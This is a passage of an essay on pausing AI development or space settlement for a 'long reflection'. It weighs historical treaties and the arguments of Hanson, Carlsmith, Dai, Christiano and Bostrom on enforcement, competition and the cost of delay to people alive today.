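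Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica before the treaty, and some of the claims overlapped. The parties agreed that every country would keep its claims, and that nothing anyone did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken them. They also gave each other the right to inspect any station at any time. The biologists' moratorium was simpler. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. About seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety precautions matched to the risk.

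### Why some of them held

The parties that kept their agreements gave up little by doing so. In 1959 nobody could make much money from Antarctica, and the biologists lost only a few months on a few experiments. The biologists also depended on each other for publication, grants and jobs, so anyone who cheated would have had trouble benefiting from the results. Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union each broke a promise when they thought they had a lot to gain.

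Everyone could see the invasions, so better monitoring wouldn't have saved the League of Nations. It needed a response that left invaders worse off than if they hadn't invaded, and its members didn't want to accept the losses they would suffer by imposing one. The Antarctic Treaty mostly avoids this problem because building a new base doesn't strengthen a country's claim to the land under it, so countries have little reason to build in a hurry.

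Settling stars could work in a similar way if claims made during the wait were void, provided that Alice and Bob could still evict someone who settled early. AI development is more like nuclear testing, because a country that secretly trains a better model keeps the advantage regardless of the treaty's terms. An agreement on AI therefore can't rely on ownership rules as much as an agreement on stars can, and it needs good monitoring and a credible response to violations.

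Five cases can't prove much, especially as the successful agreements required less. But they show that people don't always use a wait to think about what they want. The organisers at Asilomar kept the discussion to safety and left out most of the ethical questions. The Antarctic parties used their time better. In 1988 they adopted rules that would have allowed mining, but some had second thoughts, and in 1991 they agreed to ban it. They could still change their minds because companies hadn't started mining.

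### Hanson's objection

Even an agreement that holds might be a mistake. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that a society that waited for centuries would have to control far more than a few dramatic decisions. Many small choices by separate people who influence each other can add up within a few decades to a change that is too expensive to reverse, such as building cities around cars. Preventing every change of this kind would require governments to coordinate much more closely than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic would. Hanson thinks such an arrangement could fairly be called a world government.

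He also thinks waiting would change people. Those who grew up in a static world of philosophical discussion might come to see it as ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could then prolong it forever.

Simple arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose 100 states must all agree to end the wait, and each is 95% likely to agree, independently. All of them will agree less than 1% of the time. Letting any one state end the wait is no better, because if each has a 5% chance of wanting to, at least one almost certainly will. A majority vote avoids both problems but requires the losing side to accept the result, and some losing states might be strong enough to refuse.

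Defenders of the long reflection can reply that society needs to rule out only irreversible changes and could let everything else go on as usual. But few changes are literally impossible to reverse. Alice could take back a star that Bob had settled if she were willing to fight a terrible war. So somebody has to decide how hard a change must be to reverse before the agreement forbids it, and a cautious limit would mean forbidding a great deal.

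Other defenders correctly point out that a static society is possible, since people lived for tens of thousands of years with almost no technological change. But that history also makes it easier to believe that a static society could last much longer than anyone intended.

Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. His objection is therefore very strong against a 10,000-year reflection but fairly weak against a ten-year ban on settling stars. It gives Alice and Bob good reasons to keep the list of forbidden acts short and let the ban expire unless they renew it.

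### The power to make everyone wait

Whoever enforces a wait also needs power over everyone else. Carlsmith lists measures that might be needed to restrain competition that good values would lose, including limits on reproduction, technology, military power and space settlement, and a ban on creating agents who care only about growth. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

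Carlsmith warns that such controls could turn out totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant, shutting out people with better ideas, though supporters usually imagine the best version. The controllers would also need enormous foresight, because competition could start again inside their own institutions. Carlsmith still favours a good deal of restraint.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of their treaty, which puts AI hardware under central control and tracks researchers. They argue that racing is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. The comparison is fair if the treaty prevents that outcome. But if the treaty collapses after ten years, whoever takes over the monitoring system will know where all the chips are and who can use them. IFP proposes avoiding regulatory systems likely to be misused,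 though it may be hard to tell in advance which ones those are.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the risks of superintelligence, lists other ways a pause on AI could backfire. An exemption for national security could push research into the military, where fewer people can question it. Pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterward could be explosive, for much the same reason that Gan's agreement gets harder to keep. A brief moratorium might also quietly become permanent.

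How much control Alice and Bob need depends on what they forbid. A ban on launches requires watching launch sites, but a ban on creating certain kinds of minds could require watching every powerful computer, and perhaps judging what people and AI systems value. Carlsmith's worry applies much more to the second ban.

### Does competition keep thinking honest?

Wei Dai raises a different objection, which applies to decoupling as much as to a pause. Perhaps people have reasoned as well as they have only because they had to compete. Dai suggests that modern standards of evidence and argument came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to get richer. If that pressure disappeared, standards might get worse and nothing would correct them.

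Dai also describes how this could happen. People hold beliefs partly to show others what kind of person they are, so beliefs can drift like fashions, for reasons unrelated to truth. In the past, groups that happened to drift towards better ways of thinking outcompeted the rest. Without competition, beliefs would keep drifting, but better ways of thinking would no longer be selected for. Another reader of Christiano's essay asked what would motivate people to think and argue at all, given that they now do it partly to win status, jobs and allies.

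Christiano agrees that competition is an important check on people's reasoning and finds it scary to remove. But he sees little evidence that societies would get permanently worse at thinking if everyone were safe and comfortable. He points out that threats of violence and insecure property seem to play an essential part in many cases where societies have regressed.

Dai thinks that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano's estimate is lower. He guesses that about 10% is at risk from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thinks competition might prevent half of the first kind and very little of the second. On his figures, removing competition would reduce the future's value by roughly 5%.

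Neither guess rests on much evidence, but how well competition corrects a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. Competition punishes mistakes that make an actor poorer or weaker. If Bob misjudges the strength of a metal, his probes fail and his rivals overtake him. But he may do better than a rival who treats digital minds well if he wrongly decides that they can't suffer. So competition is a useful check on beliefs about how the world works but a poor or even harmful one on beliefs about what is worth aiming for, and people deciding what to do with the stars need to get both right.

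Christiano would like to keep some of competition's discipline without its damage. States could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. People who are deliberating could also look for decisions that would make them lose in open competition, and ask whether they still endorse those decisions. He is also inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, so that a group that talks itself into a bad idea can't lock that idea in before recognizing the mistake.

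### People who would die waiting

A year's delay may take very little from the long-run future, but it could deprive some people alive today of almost all the life they would otherwise have had. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

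In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would lengthen people's lives on average even if it had nearly a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Bostrom doesn't treat this as an acceptable risk, and goes on to more realistic models.

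On the same figures, someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year, so a year's delay reduces their life expectancy by about 35 years. For the delay to be worthwhile for them, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points. The model overstates the loss from a short wait for the world as a whole, because about 62 million people actually die each year, which is less than 1% of those alive.

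Waiting would also be much riskier for some people than for others. By the same method, a person expected to live five more years has about an 18% chance of dying during a one-year wait and an 86% chance of dying during a ten-year one. For someone expected to live 60 more years, the figures are about 2% and 15%. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, while those who are young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. If young, healthy officials negotiate the length of a pause, they may not notice how much risk they are asking others to accept.

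His later models allow for safety research that makes a launch less dangerous over time. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. Safety work would probably go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the actual system. It would also be a good time for reflection, because people would have much better advisers than they have now. But competitors would also be most tempted to break an agreement to wait at that point.

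In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He says in the online discussion of the paper that he wouldn't argue this view is correct, only that it may be part of the correct view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who cares about future generations will accept a longer delay to avoid extinction or a permanent mistake, but the people who die in the meantime still lose just as much.

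How much they lose depends on which acts the agreement puts off. A ban on settling other stars wouldn't delay any cures. The treaty by Scher and colleagues could delay many, because it would stop development of more capable general AI, with exceptions for safe systems built for particular uses. Alice and Bob could lose less by letting their AI systems work on medicine while they think about the stars. But a system that can cure ageing can probably also design better probes, so each would have to check what the other's systems were working on.
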